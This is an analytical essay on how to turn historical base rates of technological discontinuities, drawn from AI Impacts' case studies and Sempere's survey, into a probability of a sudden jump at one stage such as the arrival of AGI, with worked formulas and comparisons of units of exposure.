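# Estimating the chance of a sudden jump at one stage of a technology from the jumps in its whole development history

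## What is a technological discontinuity, and why does it matter when in a technology's history it falls?

A technological discontinuity, or jump, is an advance that carries some measure of a technology far above the level its past trend predicted. Most technologies usually improve in small steps, so extending the trend a few years ahead gives a fairly accurate forecast. Jumps are occasional exceptions. The first nuclear weapons, for example, increased the energy explosives released per unit of weight by an amount that would have taken about seven thousand years at the previous rate of progress.

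Forecasters study past jumps mainly to learn about future ones. They usually worry about a jump during one stretch of one technology's history, such as the years when a weapon first becomes able to destroy a city, or when an AI system first matches people in general ability. An obvious starting point is the share of technologies that ever had a jump. But that share covers whole histories, some of them centuries long, and a technology can jump at some point in its history without jumping during the stretch in question.

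### Measuring a jump

Measuring a discontinuity starts with a metric, which is any measure of progress that people have recorded over time, such as the top speed of aircraft, the height of the tallest building or the price of a book. Whether explosives jumped in 1945 depends on the metric. The seven-thousand-year figure for nuclear weapons comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of case studies by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for evidence about the future of AI. The same investigation found no clear sign, though on weak evidence, that the bombs delivered more explosive power for the money.

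AI Impacts gives the size of a jump in years: how much earlier did the new level arrive than the old trend would have delivered it? Its worked example goes like this. The last record, five years ago, stood at 600 units, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. Now a new development reaches 800 units. That is a gain of 200 units, which at 2 units a year amounts to 100 years of progress. Five years really did go by, so the trend already accounts for five of the hundred, and the other 95 are the discontinuity. As a formula:

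size of the jump in years = (new record − last record) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last record

(800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95

Put another way, the old trend would have needed another 95 years to get to 800.

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and one of at least 100 years "large", so this example falls just short of large. If the analyst had put the earlier rate at 1.9 units a year instead of 2, the gain would be worth about 105 years, and the jump would be slightly over 100. The size of the jump also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. If the analyst assumed exponential growth, a constant percentage each year (here a third of one percent, which is 2 units on 600), going from 600 to 800 would take about 86 years, and the jump would shrink to 81.

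With real data the spread can be far wider. AI Impacts compared the SS *Great Eastern*, an enormous nineteenth-century civilian ship, with the trend for the British navy's largest warships because it lacked a full record of the world's largest ships. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But AI Impacts points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that warship size had been growing more like a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards a vertical line. The ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve, depending on whether size is measured by tonnage or displacement.

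This is why AI Impacts adds a second test, which is a matter of judgment. A jump counts as "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point lies well outside any plausible continuation of it. A large robust discontinuity must also equal at least 100 years of past progress in a single jump.

The formula cannot handle one kind of jump, from zero to a positive value. If a metric has always been zero, its earlier rate of progress is zero, so the first positive value counts as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a brand of scooter, whose number in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production. The first powered flight was a more interesting jump of the same kind. Because every metric that starts at zero must make such a jump if there is to be any progress, AI Impacts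 treats these cases separately and excludes them from its low estimate of how often technologies jump.

### Jumps, bends and plain speed

A jump is a change in level, separate from any change in the rate of progress. One record lands far above the trend line, after which progress may continue at its old rate from the higher starting point, or speed up and stay faster. Sometimes a jump and a lasting increase in the rate happen together. In 1987 a new ceramic material raised the highest temperature at which any known substance superconducts (conducts electricity without resistance), and AI Impacts put the jump at 140 years. Around the same time, the rate of progress rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year.

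Growth in the land speed record sped up sharply, but with a much smaller jump. Soon after the first jet-propelled car, the record went from its recent growth of 1.8 miles per hour each year to 164. Yet no single record was more than ten years ahead of a linear trend through the whole series. Even when AI Impacts split the series into several trends, the largest jump it found equaled 25 years of progress at the previous rate.

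When data are sparse, an increase in the rate of progress can look like a jump. If the yearly rate in the 600-unit example rose from 2 units to 20 right after the last record, with no jump, someone taking yearly readings would see 620 units after one year. That is ten years of progress at the old rate in one year, a discontinuity of nine years, which is too small to make the list. Someone whose next reading came after five years would see 700 units and calculate a discontinuity of 45 years from the same history. The long record of book production in Western Europe has readings only every fifty or a hundred years, so the jumps that AI Impacts measured there after the printing press arrived may partly reflect a rise in the growth rate. The doubling time of book production did fall at about that point, from 104 years to 43.

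Progress can also be fast without any jump or bend. Telecommunications engineers track the product of bandwidth and distance, roughly how much information a link can carry and how far. This measure grew rapidly between 1840 and 2015, as telegraph wires gave way to technologies such as optical fibre, but AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in that trend.

People arguing about AI often confuse fast progress with discontinuous progress, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* is largely an attempt to distinguish the two. The standard example is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. AI Impacts observes that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before, though it might look much like one to the people living through it.

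*A prior for technological discontinuities*, by the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2020), surveys past jumps in technology. A commenter objected that anyone who searches enough archives can find a metric on which almost any development looks smooth, and suggested asking instead whether the development moved faster than the people it affected could make decisions. Progress in large ships, for example, may have been gradual in Europe but sudden for the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he had not been looking for smooth curves. He counted wartime radar as a discontinuity, even though it went through many versions that were each slightly better than the last, because heavy state funding made it improve so quickly.

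By the definition above, radar might well count as fast progress rather than a discontinuity. The objection has some force as a warning about metrics, since a graph that only a few specialists follow is weak evidence of how prepared everyone else will be. But a measure is still needed, because without one, two people can agree about every event in the history of radar and still disagree about whether radar jumped.

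### From a whole history to one stage

A base rate is how often something happened in a set of comparable cases, called the reference class. Forecasters use it as a starting probability for a new case. If 12 of 50 technologies jumped at some time in their development, the base rate is 24%, and a forecaster who knows nothing else about a fifty-first technology might start there.

The 24% estimates a lifetime probability, which is the chance of at least one jump somewhere in the technology's whole history. Somebody worried about a critical stage, the part of the development whose outcome matters to them, needs a stage probability, which is the chance of a jump within that part.

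The altitude record shows how much a technology's whole history can differ from a single stage of it. AI Impacts found six jumps of more than ten years in the greatest height reached by any man-made object, starting with the first balloons. A balloon flight in 1784 raised the record by the equivalent of 1,032 years of earlier progress, and another in 1803 by the equivalent of 1,693 years. Well over a century later, when objects first reached space, conventionally a height of 100 kilometres, the jumps were much smaller. German V-2 rockets took the record to 85 kilometres in 1942 and to about 175 in 1944, and the largest jump between those two heights was equivalent to 11 years of progress.

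For a given technology and size of jump, the stage probability cannot be higher than the lifetime probability, because a jump within the stage is also a jump within the history. It is harder to say how much lower it should be, and people disagreed about this in an exchange about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans in general ability.

In the autumn of 2021, several people who work on AI risk, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, debated in writing whether AI would improve gradually up to human level and beyond. Shah wanted to start from history. He wrote that if one technology in twenty had some striking property, such as a sudden jump in something people care about, then 5% is a sensible starting point for the next technology, which can be adjusted for the details of that technology. For AI, he started at about 5% and saw no detail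 that should move it far. He assumed the one-in-twenty figure to illustrate the reasoning and did not support it with a careful count.

Sempere did have a count. In December 2021 he objected that the base rate he had found for big discontinuities was much higher than the 5% that kept coming up in the discussion. His figure was 24%, which he had reached by judging fifty technologies from a list on Wikipedia. ("Big" was his own judgment and does not correspond to the 100-year threshold.)

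A commenter replied that Sempere's prior covered the entire development of a technology, so for AI it should give the chance of a jump at some point in AI's development. The prior for a jump around the point where AI becomes AGI would be much lower, though one could raise it if there were particular reasons to expect a jump there. Shah similarly replied that 24% was pretty reasonable for a big discontinuity at some point in a field's history, and that 5% for one specific region of the curve could easily be compatible with it. He also had reasons specific to AI for going below 5%.

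The commenter and Shah were right that the two figures answer different questions, and nothing in Sempere's survey contradicts them. His 2020 post described the chance of a discontinuity within a technology's "lifetime". But the survey is compatible with any stage probability from zero to 24%, so compatibility is a weak test of the 5% figure. For 5% to be right, about one in five of the technologies that ever jump (5 divided by 24 is 0.21) would have to jump in the stage that corresponds to AGI. That share seems high if the stage is a few years out of a long history, but it might be too low if most of the serious work on the technology happens in those years. The exchange did not settle which is the case, so the 5% remained a plausible guess that nobody had derived from the 24%.

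If AI jumped just as it reached general human ability, governments and researchers would have little warning or time to prepare. AI Impacts adds that whoever held the first such system might gain a decisive advantage. An equally large jump much earlier, when AI was still well short of human ability, would leave time to respond and might serve as a warning.

AI Impacts approaches the AGI question in two steps. It first asks how likely a discontinuity would be if one knew nothing special about AGI, then reviews the arguments that AGI is different. When the starting figure is the rate of jumps over technologies' whole histories, as Sempere's is, the forecaster must convert it into a probability for the one stage before adjusting for whatever is special about that stage.

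## How often have technologies jumped at any point in their history?

Two surveys of past jumps cover enough technologies to give a base rate. AI Impacts measured each case with data, but its researchers looked for cases that seemed likely to contain jumps. Sempere started from a list compiled without jumps in mind and judged each technology mostly from Wikipedia. The AI Impacts survey gives a rate of 32% and Sempere's gives 24%, but these aren't directly comparable because the 32% refers to a much stricter kind of jump. By that standard, Sempere's sample would give something like 8% or 10%.

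### Thirty-eight trends, chosen because they looked abrupt

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers found the cases. They asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for abrupt graphs, and offered to pay for good examples. The magazine Discover reported rewards of $50 to $500. The researchers received about ninety suggestions and, for each one, looked for historical data on something the change should have affected. For a claim that fishing hooks suddenly got much stronger in 1997, for example, they might have looked up the hooks' strength, their cost, or how many fish a single hook could catch. They dropped many suggestions because they couldn't find data. At the end of 2019, there were still around fifty that they had not investigated or not finished investigating.

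That left 21 areas of technology and 38 trends, since some areas had several metrics. In these trends AI Impacts found 88 jumps of more than ten years. The number shrinks if one asks for size, for robustness (a clear break from a well-established trend), or for both:

| Kind of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one | Share of the 38 trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 88 | 20 | 53% |
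| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 | 39% |
| More than 10 years and robust | 20 | 16 | 42% |
| At least 100 years and robust | 14 | 12 | 32% |

Requiring a robust trend excludes more jumps than requiring a large jump does. Most of the 88 jumps came from trends with data so sparse or irregular that a new point some distance from the trend line was not very surprising.

Ten events produced the 14 large robust discontinuities. AI Impacts lists the Pyramid of Djoser (about 2650 BC), the SS *Great Eastern*, the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight (1919), the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun (a German First World War gun that could shoot 25 miles into the air), the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and the ceramic superconductor of 1987. Some events count more than once because the pyramid was a jump on three measures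 of structure height, the *Great Eastern* on both tonnage and displacement, and the flight on the speed of both passengers and weapons across the Atlantic. The 12 trends are therefore not independent pieces of evidence. Nine of the 21 areas (43%) contain a large robust discontinuity.

AI Impacts calls its 32% figure a loose upper bound on how often technologies in general jump. Its researchers wanted to learn how easy it is to find large jumps and what circumstances produce them. They followed no formal procedure for choosing cases and sought out technologies with a reputation for abruptness, so a trend picked at random should jump less often.

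The figure is loose partly because the study doesn't show how much the selection inflated it. The true rate could be 25% or 2%. The researchers also followed some trends for only a short part of their history, which could make the figure too low. Their image recognition series ran from 2010 to 2012 and their chess series from 1984 to 2018. Both count as trends without a jump of more than ten years, though longer series might have contained one. The method also skips the first two points in each series, because they have no previous trend to compare with, so it can't count a jump right at the start of a record. The selection probably affects the figure more than these gaps do, given how hard the researchers looked for jumps.

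### The choice of metric

Nuclear weapons jumped in explosive power per unit of weight, but not clearly in power per dollar. Power per unit of weight is usually measured relative to TNT. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful. Fat Man, one of the bombs of 1945, was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The seven-thousand-year figure assumes an exponential trend, but AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* still gives more than three thousand years for a linear trend, or for an exponential one that leaves out early gunpowder.

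The same case study compares costs, in 2014 dollars. By 1946, the United States had built nine bombs of about 20 kilotons each. An additional bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or about $111,000 per ton with the cost of the whole Manhattan Project spread over the nine. TNT had cost around $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison favors TNT, because its price covers only the explosive, not the rest of a conventional bomb. There is also no long series of prices to extrapolate from. Still, it is hard to find even a clear improvement in cost-effectiveness in these numbers, let alone a large jump.

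AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements there and can find plenty of small ones. The wider collection of trends fits this idea. AI Impacts sorted its metrics by how closely they track what a technology is for. Sixteen trends followed a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and 13 of those had at least one jump of more than ten years. Six trends more closely measured how well a product did its job, such as the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day. Only two of those had a jump, and neither jump was large. However, six trends is a small sample, and it was not random.

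Small changes in the question can matter as much as the choice between power and cost. The 1858 telegraph cable was a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of sending a 140-character message across the Atlantic. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, and AI Impacts points out that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

Aircraft give a similar result. The transatlantic flight of 1919 was about 350 years ahead of the trend in how fast a military payload could cross the ocean. Yet the airspeed record had no jump of more than ten years until 1956, when one flight was 19 years ahead of its trend. Planes had been getting faster for a long time without affecting the Atlantic record, because they could not fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. Once they could, years of gradual gains in speed appeared in that record all at once.

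### The choice of curve

With ships, the main difficulty is deciding what the earlier trend was. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* follows the largest warships of the British navy from 1637 to 1876. Their tonnage (an old measure of cargo capacity) grew roughly in a straight line until 1804 and exponentially after that. Eleven ships were ten or more years ahead of those trends. HMS *Warrior*, one of the first two warships with armour plating and an iron hull, was 77 years ahead in 1860. Measured by displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside, there were six jumps. If one fits a hyperbola instead, no warship is more than ten years ahead on either measure, and the *Warrior*'s lead falls from 77 years to nine.

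The lack of jumps from the hyperbola near the end of the series is weak evidence that warships grew smoothly, because the curve goes to infinity in about 1869. A ship launched in 1860 could not be more than nine years ahead of such a curve, whatever its size. Similarly, the *Great Eastern* of 1858 was 11 years ahead of this curve, which was the most it could have been. AI Impacts notes this problem. The earlier ships are better evidence. HMS *Queen* was 41 years ahead of the exponential trend in 1839 but less than ten years ahead of the hyperbola, even though a ship could then have been up to 30 years ahead of it.

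The choice also affects the headline rate. Two of the 12 trends with a large robust discontinuity qualify because of the *Great Eastern*. Choosing the hyperbola would remove both, leaving 10 of 38 trends, or 26%.

Sempere ran into the same difficulty in an earlier study, *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, with the time needed to travel around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend if progress is measured in hours saved, but 27.5 years ahead if every halving of the time counts as equal progress. Sempere also studied the ship *Great Eastern*, but warned that it was a poor guide to base rates because it had come to his attention for being surprising. He suggested that working through a ready-made list of fields might be more fruitful.

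### Fifty technologies from a ready-made list

*A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) classifies 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. It treats the list as good enough, though probably skewed towards technologies that come easily to mind and towards the English-speaking world. By its assessment, 19 of the technologies had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably did not. It counts 12 of the discontinuities as big: those in aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, automobiles, transistors and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA.

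A survey based on reading rather than measurement can include jumps for which nobody kept good figures, but its results depend on one person's impressions. In *Added techprior database*, Sempere (2020) recorded a short reason for each verdict. He counted aviation because he judged the Wright brothers more analytical and capable than anyone before them. He put "probably not" for chromatography, a family of techniques for separating chemical mixtures, but added that he hardly knew the field and that any of the newer types could have been a discontinuity. The 50 technologies include perpetual motion machines, though he noted that none of them work. The transistor is among the 12 big jumps, although its entry only says "maybe".

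Removing one or two odd entries would hardly change the 24% figure. A general tendency to see jumps would change it more, and Sempere suspected he had this tendency because he was already interested in discontinuities. He thought pooling several people's judgments would help.

Shah supplied a second opinion on the big ones when the survey came up in the debate about AGI. He went through all 12, warning that he knew very little about most of these fields, and he doubted that four of them were jumps in any measure that mattered:

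- **Petroleum.** Its use took off after about 1850. Shah replied that this happens whenever a better product replaces a worse one, and that the useful question was whether people's ability to heat their homes or travel long distances had jumped.
- **Radar.** Fast progress from heavy spending is what someone who believes in continuous progress would predict.
- **Radio.** It looked to him like very fast progress from frequent innovations.
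- **The transistor.** Sempere had in mind the MOSFET, the type that made integrated circuits possible. At first it was slower and less reliable than the existing type, and its advantages took decades of further work. Another participant cited figures from the economist William Nordhaus, in which the growth of computing power per dollar hardly changed when the MOSFET appeared in 1959.

Without those four, 8 of the 50 technologies had a big jump, or 16%. Shah gave less weight to four more, but mostly because he thought they were irrelevant to AI. Flight, spaceflight and PCR went from nothing to something, or nearly so, and few people had tried to speed up car production before Henry Ford did. The car still belongs in a count of how often technologies have jumped. The other three would drop out of any count that excludes zero-to-one jumps, as AI Impacts' low estimate does. Shah also described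 nuclear weapons as zero-to-one, but explosives had a long record before 1945, so that jump can be measured on at least one metric.

Shah's doubts about radio rest partly on a curve that makes its history look smooth, and he admitted that he would not have chosen such a curve before seeing the data. The commenter on Sempere's survey had objected to this kind of hindsight. Sempere's second reply to that commenter was that if he had explained away real jumps in this way, his 24% would be too low, because he would have counted them among his medium and small cases. That is true, but if he saw jumps that were not there, 24% is too high.

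### Putting the two counts on the same scale

Sempere guessed that about a third of his big discontinuities would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 technologies in 50, or 8%. He thought the test was too strict, because it excludes jumps that probably happened but have poor data. For example, the fall in book prices after the printing press does not pass.

A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts study described how its cases were filtered. People suggested a few technologies that might have jumped, and some of those still looked promising after a little research. Data then confirmed a jump of more than ten years for some of the promising ones, and some of these jumps proved large and robust. The 32% is the share of promising candidates that turned out to have a large and robust jump. The commenter thought Sempere's 24% was roughly the share of all technologies that would have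 become promising candidates.

If that is right, the two percentages are not rival estimates of the same thing, and a forecaster should multiply them:

0.24 × 0.32 ≈ 0.08

The result is again 8%, now using a measured pass rate instead of Sempere's guess. This assumes that none of the 38 technologies outside his big group would pass the stricter test, and the figure would be higher if any did.

Eight of Sempere's 50 technologies were also among AI Impacts' cases. He had rated seven of them as plausibly big and the eighth as a medium "maybe". Three of the eight turned out to have large, robust discontinuities. Leaving out the "maybe", that is 3 of 7, or 43%, which would raise the combined estimate from 8% to about 10%. But Sempere pointed out that eight cases are weak evidence. If the true pass rate were 32%, exactly three of eight would pass 27% of the time, and exactly two would pass 28%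 of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the pass rate, given 3 out of 7, runs from about 10% to 82%.

### Broad fields and narrow ones

The same commenter pointed out that the list includes fields as broad as robotics and products as narrow as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies and counts as having jumped if any one of them did, so jumps could be common among broad fields even if they were rare in any single technology. If a field contains ten technologies, each with an independent 3% chance of ever jumping, the chance that at least one of them jumps is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%.

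Sempere checked this by sorting his 50 entries into broad and less broad, mostly by whether they had more than one broad subcategory and partly by feel. Big discontinuities appeared in 24% of each group. (His percentages match 5 of 21 broad fields and 7 of 29 narrower ones.) Medium ones were more common in the broad fields, at 29% compared with 10%. He suggested that a broad field might offer more places for a jump, but that each jump would move the whole field less, and that it may be easier to improve candle-making by 1% than aviation by 1%. The groups are so small that the check could easily have missed a considerable difference, so it does not rule out the commenter's point.

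A field's breadth matters here because AI looks more like robotics than like condoms. The commenter thought a rate of about 42% might be right for AI if it counts as a broad field. That seems too high as a starting point, since 3 of 7 is the pass rate among fields that already looked promising, and most fields on the list did not. The commenter also noted that a jump somewhere in AI might not worry anyone. A sudden improvement at diagnosing cancer would be much less alarming than one at predicting geopolitics.

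### Looking for jumps in patents

Both counts depend on someone's judgment about what to include. A more systematic method would search all the patents in a field. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, tested five ways of doing this. They simulated networks of 600 to 30,000 patents citing one another over thirty years. Each network contained one planted patent that joined two separate lines of knowledge and went on to dominate later work. Their best measure combined how much later patents built on a given patent with how many lines of development met in it. It ranked the planted patent in the top three 96% to 99% of the time. They also tried it on real patents for magnetic data storage, and it gave high ranks to the three patents behind a sensor that experts already regarded as a breakthrough.

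This could be a good way to find candidates without relying on fame. It does not yet give a base rate, because every ranking has a top three, whether or not anything dramatic happened in the field. A count would need a minimum patent score.

Park and Magee also doubted that breakthroughs in knowledge show up as jumps in performance. They argued that long-run studies find exponential improvement in every technological domain, and that no known results showed a statistically reliable discontinuity. Apparent leaps are to be expected when a field moves fast and data are missing. This seriously challenges AI Impacts' sparser series, though AI Impacts has a robustness test for much the same reason.

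The disagreement over the clearest cases may be about definitions. Park and Magee define a domain by its function and the body of knowledge it uses. Chemical and nuclear explosives do the same job but draw on different bodies of knowledge, so the jump of 1945 would fall between two domains. So would the changes from ship to telegraph, from ship to plane and from plane to missile, all of which are on AI Impacts' list of ten. Progress could be smooth within each domain and still jump when a new domain takes over a job. A forecaster who cares about the job, regardless of what does it, should count those jumps.

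### A range to start from

A reasonable estimate is that a technology chosen without regard to whether it jumped has about a 10% chance of a large robust discontinuity somewhere in its history, though anything from 5% to 20% seems defensible. The low end comes from accepting Shah's doubts about the four cases and Sempere's guess that a third would pass (0.16 × 0.33 ≈ 0.05). The high end allows for jumps that Sempere missed and for the possibility that the sample of 50 had unusually few jumps by chance. AI Impacts' 32% is too high a starting point because of how its researchers chose their trends.

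If a smaller or less well-documented jump would matter just as much, the starting figure should be nearer 24%. Sampling error alone puts the range at about 13% to 38%, and accepting Shah's objections would lower the central figure to 16%.

AI Impacts' page on AGI describes the base rate of large discontinuities as "extremely low", but the group wrote that when it had verified only about five examples. A rate of one technology in ten is not extremely low for jumps over a whole history, though the chance of a jump at a single stage may be.

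## How does a rate over a whole history become a probability for one stage?

A forecaster might accept Sempere's 24% as the chance of a big jump somewhere in a technology's history, or the stricter 10% for a large robust discontinuity. The chance for a single stage is lower, by an amount that depends on how much of the technology's opportunity to jump falls within that stage. This opportunity is the exposure, and the expected number of jumps per unit of exposure is the hazard.

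### The formula

Suppose that the hazard is constant and that jumps arrive independently, so one jump makes another neither more nor less likely. Cut the technology's history into 100 slices with equal exposure, and let q be the chance of getting through any one slice without a jump. The chance of getting through all of them is q¹⁰⁰. This must equal 1 − P, where P is the lifetime probability, so q is the hundredth root of 1 − P. A stage of ten slices then passes without a jump with probability q¹⁰, which is (1 − P)^0.1. The number of slices makes no difference, so for a stage that holds a fraction f of the total exposure:

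stage probability = 1 − (1 − P)^f

With P at 24% and a stage that holds a tenth of the exposure:

1 − 0.76^0.1 ≈ 0.027, or 2.7%

Taking a tenth of 24% gives 2.4%, which is slightly too low because a technology that jumped twice counts only once toward the 24%. Under the formula's assumptions, technologies average 0.27 big jumps each (−ln 0.76), and a tenth of those jumps fall in the stage. The difference hardly matters for small probabilities.

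| Share of exposure in the stage (f) | Stage probability if P = 24% | Stage probability if P = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 0.10 | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.19 | 5% | 2% |
| 0.50 | 13% | 5% |
| 1.00 | 24% | 10% |

The formula can also be solved for f, the stage's share of AI's total exposure. Shah's 5% for a jump around the arrival of AGI is consistent with a lifetime probability of 24% if f = ln 0.95 ÷ ln 0.76, or about 0.19, so the AGI stage would have to contain nearly a fifth of the exposure. But if the jump has to be large and robust, with a lifetime probability of 10%, then 5% requires an f of 0.49. Someone who gives 5% for a jump of that kind is claiming either that about half of AI's exposure lies in this stage or that something about the stage makes it unusually risky.

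Medical researchers use the same conversion. *Progressive health states and transition probabilities in pediatric dental caries*, a review of studies of tooth decay in children, had to compare studies that reported the chance of getting worse over periods of different lengths, and it put them all on one period this way. It states what the method assumes: a constant hazard, independent events, and no memory of what has already happened. Another common version goes through the hazard itself. *Evaluating the health and health economic impact of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a plan for a study of delayed cancer care in Belgium, gives it as a pair of equations, where p is a probability, t a length of time and r the rate:

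r = −ln(1 − p) ÷ t and p = 1 − exp(−rt)

A constant hazard is probably a worse assumption for technologies than for teeth, since some stages may well be more likely than others to contain a jump. It is still a fair starting point for a forecaster who has no view yet about which stages those are. The harder problem is that the formula doesn't specify what f is a fraction of.

### Years or records?

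AI Impacts worked out the hazard of large robust discontinuities in two different units. Its trends averaged 0.001 of them a year. They also averaged 1.4% of new data points, which in most of these series are new records. Both figures come from the same jumps in the same trends. Now take a stage that lasts ten years and sees ten new records:

counting years: 1 − exp(−0.001 × 10) ≈ 1%

counting records: 1 − (1 − 0.014)^10 ≈ 13%

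The two answers agree for a technology that sets a new record about once every 14 years, because 1.4% per record is 14 times 0.1% per year. In a field that sets a record every year, counting records makes a jump 14 times as likely in each year of the stage as counting years does. So the forecaster has to decide whether a fast-moving field is more likely to jump in a given year than a slow one, or equally likely, with that chance spread over more records.

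A fixed chance per record can't be right when records come very often. If a public leaderboard for some task got a new top entry every week, a 1.4% chance per record would imply a more than 99.9% chance of a large robust discontinuity within ten years, simply because people update the leaderboard often. Weekly records usually each cover a tiny amount of progress, so each should have a much smaller chance of being worth a century of progress. The 1.4% comes from series in which records were often years or decades apart, so it probably overstates the risk where records come faster.

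Counting years is also difficult because some years contain far more activity than others. The 0.001 is an average of the trends' separate yearly rates. AI Impacts also divided all the jumps by all the years in all the trends, and got only about 0.0002 a year. The gap comes from the long, empty stretches at the start of some series. If one trend had 100 years of data and one jump, and another had 4,900 years of data and none, the average of their yearly rates would be 0.005, but one jump in 5,000 years is 0.0002. Both calculations are valid, but the second treats a year in ancient Egypt as equal to a year in the twentieth century, which hardly anyone would want in a forecast about modern research.

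Ordinary technologies probably have large robust discontinuities only about a quarter as often as these selected trends (8% instead of 32%). Adjusting for this lowers the ten-year figure from 1% to about 0.25% and the ten-record figure from 13% to about 3.4%. The correction is rough, and the two figures still differ by about the same factor.

This problem differs from a related one that does have a clean solution. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. Both use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record before calculating a rate. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a two-thirds chance that the next decade will also be quiet. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, about 52%. Their answers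 differ only because they divided the same record into different numbers of trials.

Sevilla and Erdil remove the disagreement by letting events arrive at a continuous rate. If S events occurred in T years, the chance of none in the next t years is:

(1 + t/T)^−(S+1)

Only the ratio t/T matters, so measuring time in years or months gives the same answer. The same is true of the conversion formula above, because f is also a ratio. But if records become more or less frequent over time, the ratio in years differs from the ratio in records. Which one to use depends on what one believes produces jumps.

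### Davidson's trial definitions

Tom Davidson had to make this choice for a different question, how soon researchers will build AGI. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, his report for the funder Open Philanthropy, he treats the effort to build AGI as a run of trials that all have the same unknown chance of success. Every trial so far has failed. What counts as one trial is what he calls the trial definition, and he tried three:

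| One trial | Central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% |
| A 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have ever done | 8% |
| A 1% increase in the most computing power that anyone has put into developing one AI system | 15% |

In the calendar version, Davidson began with a chance of 1 in 300 for the first year of serious work, which he took to be 1956. Under his updating rule, each failed year adds one to the denominator. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1 in 364, and the chance of at least one success in the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or 4.2%.

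For the version based on research effort, Davidson set the chance per trial so that a field growing at an ordinary 4.3% a year would get the same answer as before. Judging by the number of papers, AI was growing at about 11% a year, so it had more than ten trials (increases of 1%) a year instead of roughly four. The extra past trials lowered the estimate because they had all failed, but the extra future trials raised it by more, and it rose to 8%. The version based on computing power gave 15%, partly because computing power grew even faster and partly because Davidson thought a later starting date made more sense for it, which leaves out many of the failures.

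These forecasts estimate when AGI will arrive, not whether it will arrive by a jump, but they show how much the choice of unit matters, which also applies to estimating jumps. Davidson's central estimate nearly quadrupled when he changed the unit, even though the technology and its history stayed the same.

His reason for counting percentage increases instead of years of work also applies here. He supposed that each further 1% rise in the level of a technology represents a similar amount of real progress, and researchers need more and more work to achieve it. An example shows how this affects f. A field is 70 years old, roughly the age of AI, and the total work ever done in it has grown by 11% a year. The stage is the next ten years, and the 24% lifetime probability of a big jump applies to all 80 years.

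- If exposure is calendar time, the stage holds 10/80 of it, so f = 0.125 and the stage probability is 3.4%.
- If exposure is plain years of work, the last ten years hold 65% of all the work done in the 80, and the stage probability is 16%.
- If exposure is percentage increases in the total, steady growth supplies the same number every year, so f is back to 0.125 and the answer to 3.4%.

The 16% would be right if the ten-millionth hour of research were as likely to produce a jump as the ten-thousandth, which seems unlikely in a field where people pick the easy ideas first. Calendar time is therefore a better stand-in for effort than it looks when growth is steady, but it fails when the growth rate changes. If work on AI speeds up sharply in the years just before AGI, the stage will account for more than an eighth of the exposure by Davidson's measure, bringing the result close to Shah's 0.19.

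Calendar time also fails over very long histories. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to Davidson's report, points out that a constant yearly chance would make AGI as likely in any year of antiquity as it is today. Someone who counted every year since 5000 BC as a failure, arguing that people have wanted to automate their work since then, would cut Davidson's estimate from 4.2% to 0.22%.

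His remedy was to give the early years less weight. He tried weighting each year by world population, by world economic growth, and by growth in French income per person, as a sign of technological progress in the leading countries. On these measures, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 count for between 139 and 220 modern years, and the estimate is between 2.7% and 3.1%. If a forecaster weighted the history of jumps the same way, the thousand years of slow improvement in explosives before 1945 would count for far fewer modern years, and the hazard per modern year would rise.

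### A yearly rate from Sempere's survey

Sempere made a rough version of this correction. He first averaged the time from the earliest mention of each technology to its first big discontinuity and got 1,055 years, or about one jump per thousand years. He thought this rate was far too low, because printing, aluminium and flight all have roots in the distant past. So he left out printing, and for the other eleven technologies he counted from 1750 or from the technology's beginning, whichever came later. The waits were then 13, 31, 32, 47, 65, 92, 100, 136, 138, 152 and 163 years. Their average is 88 years, which gives a hazard of about 1.1% a year. Sempere rounded it to 1%.

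At one jump per 88 years, a ten-year stage would have an 11% chance of a big jump. Over 200 years, 90% of technologies would have at least one. But Sempere's own survey found big jumps in only 24% of technologies, so applying this rate to a technology picked at random must be a mistake.

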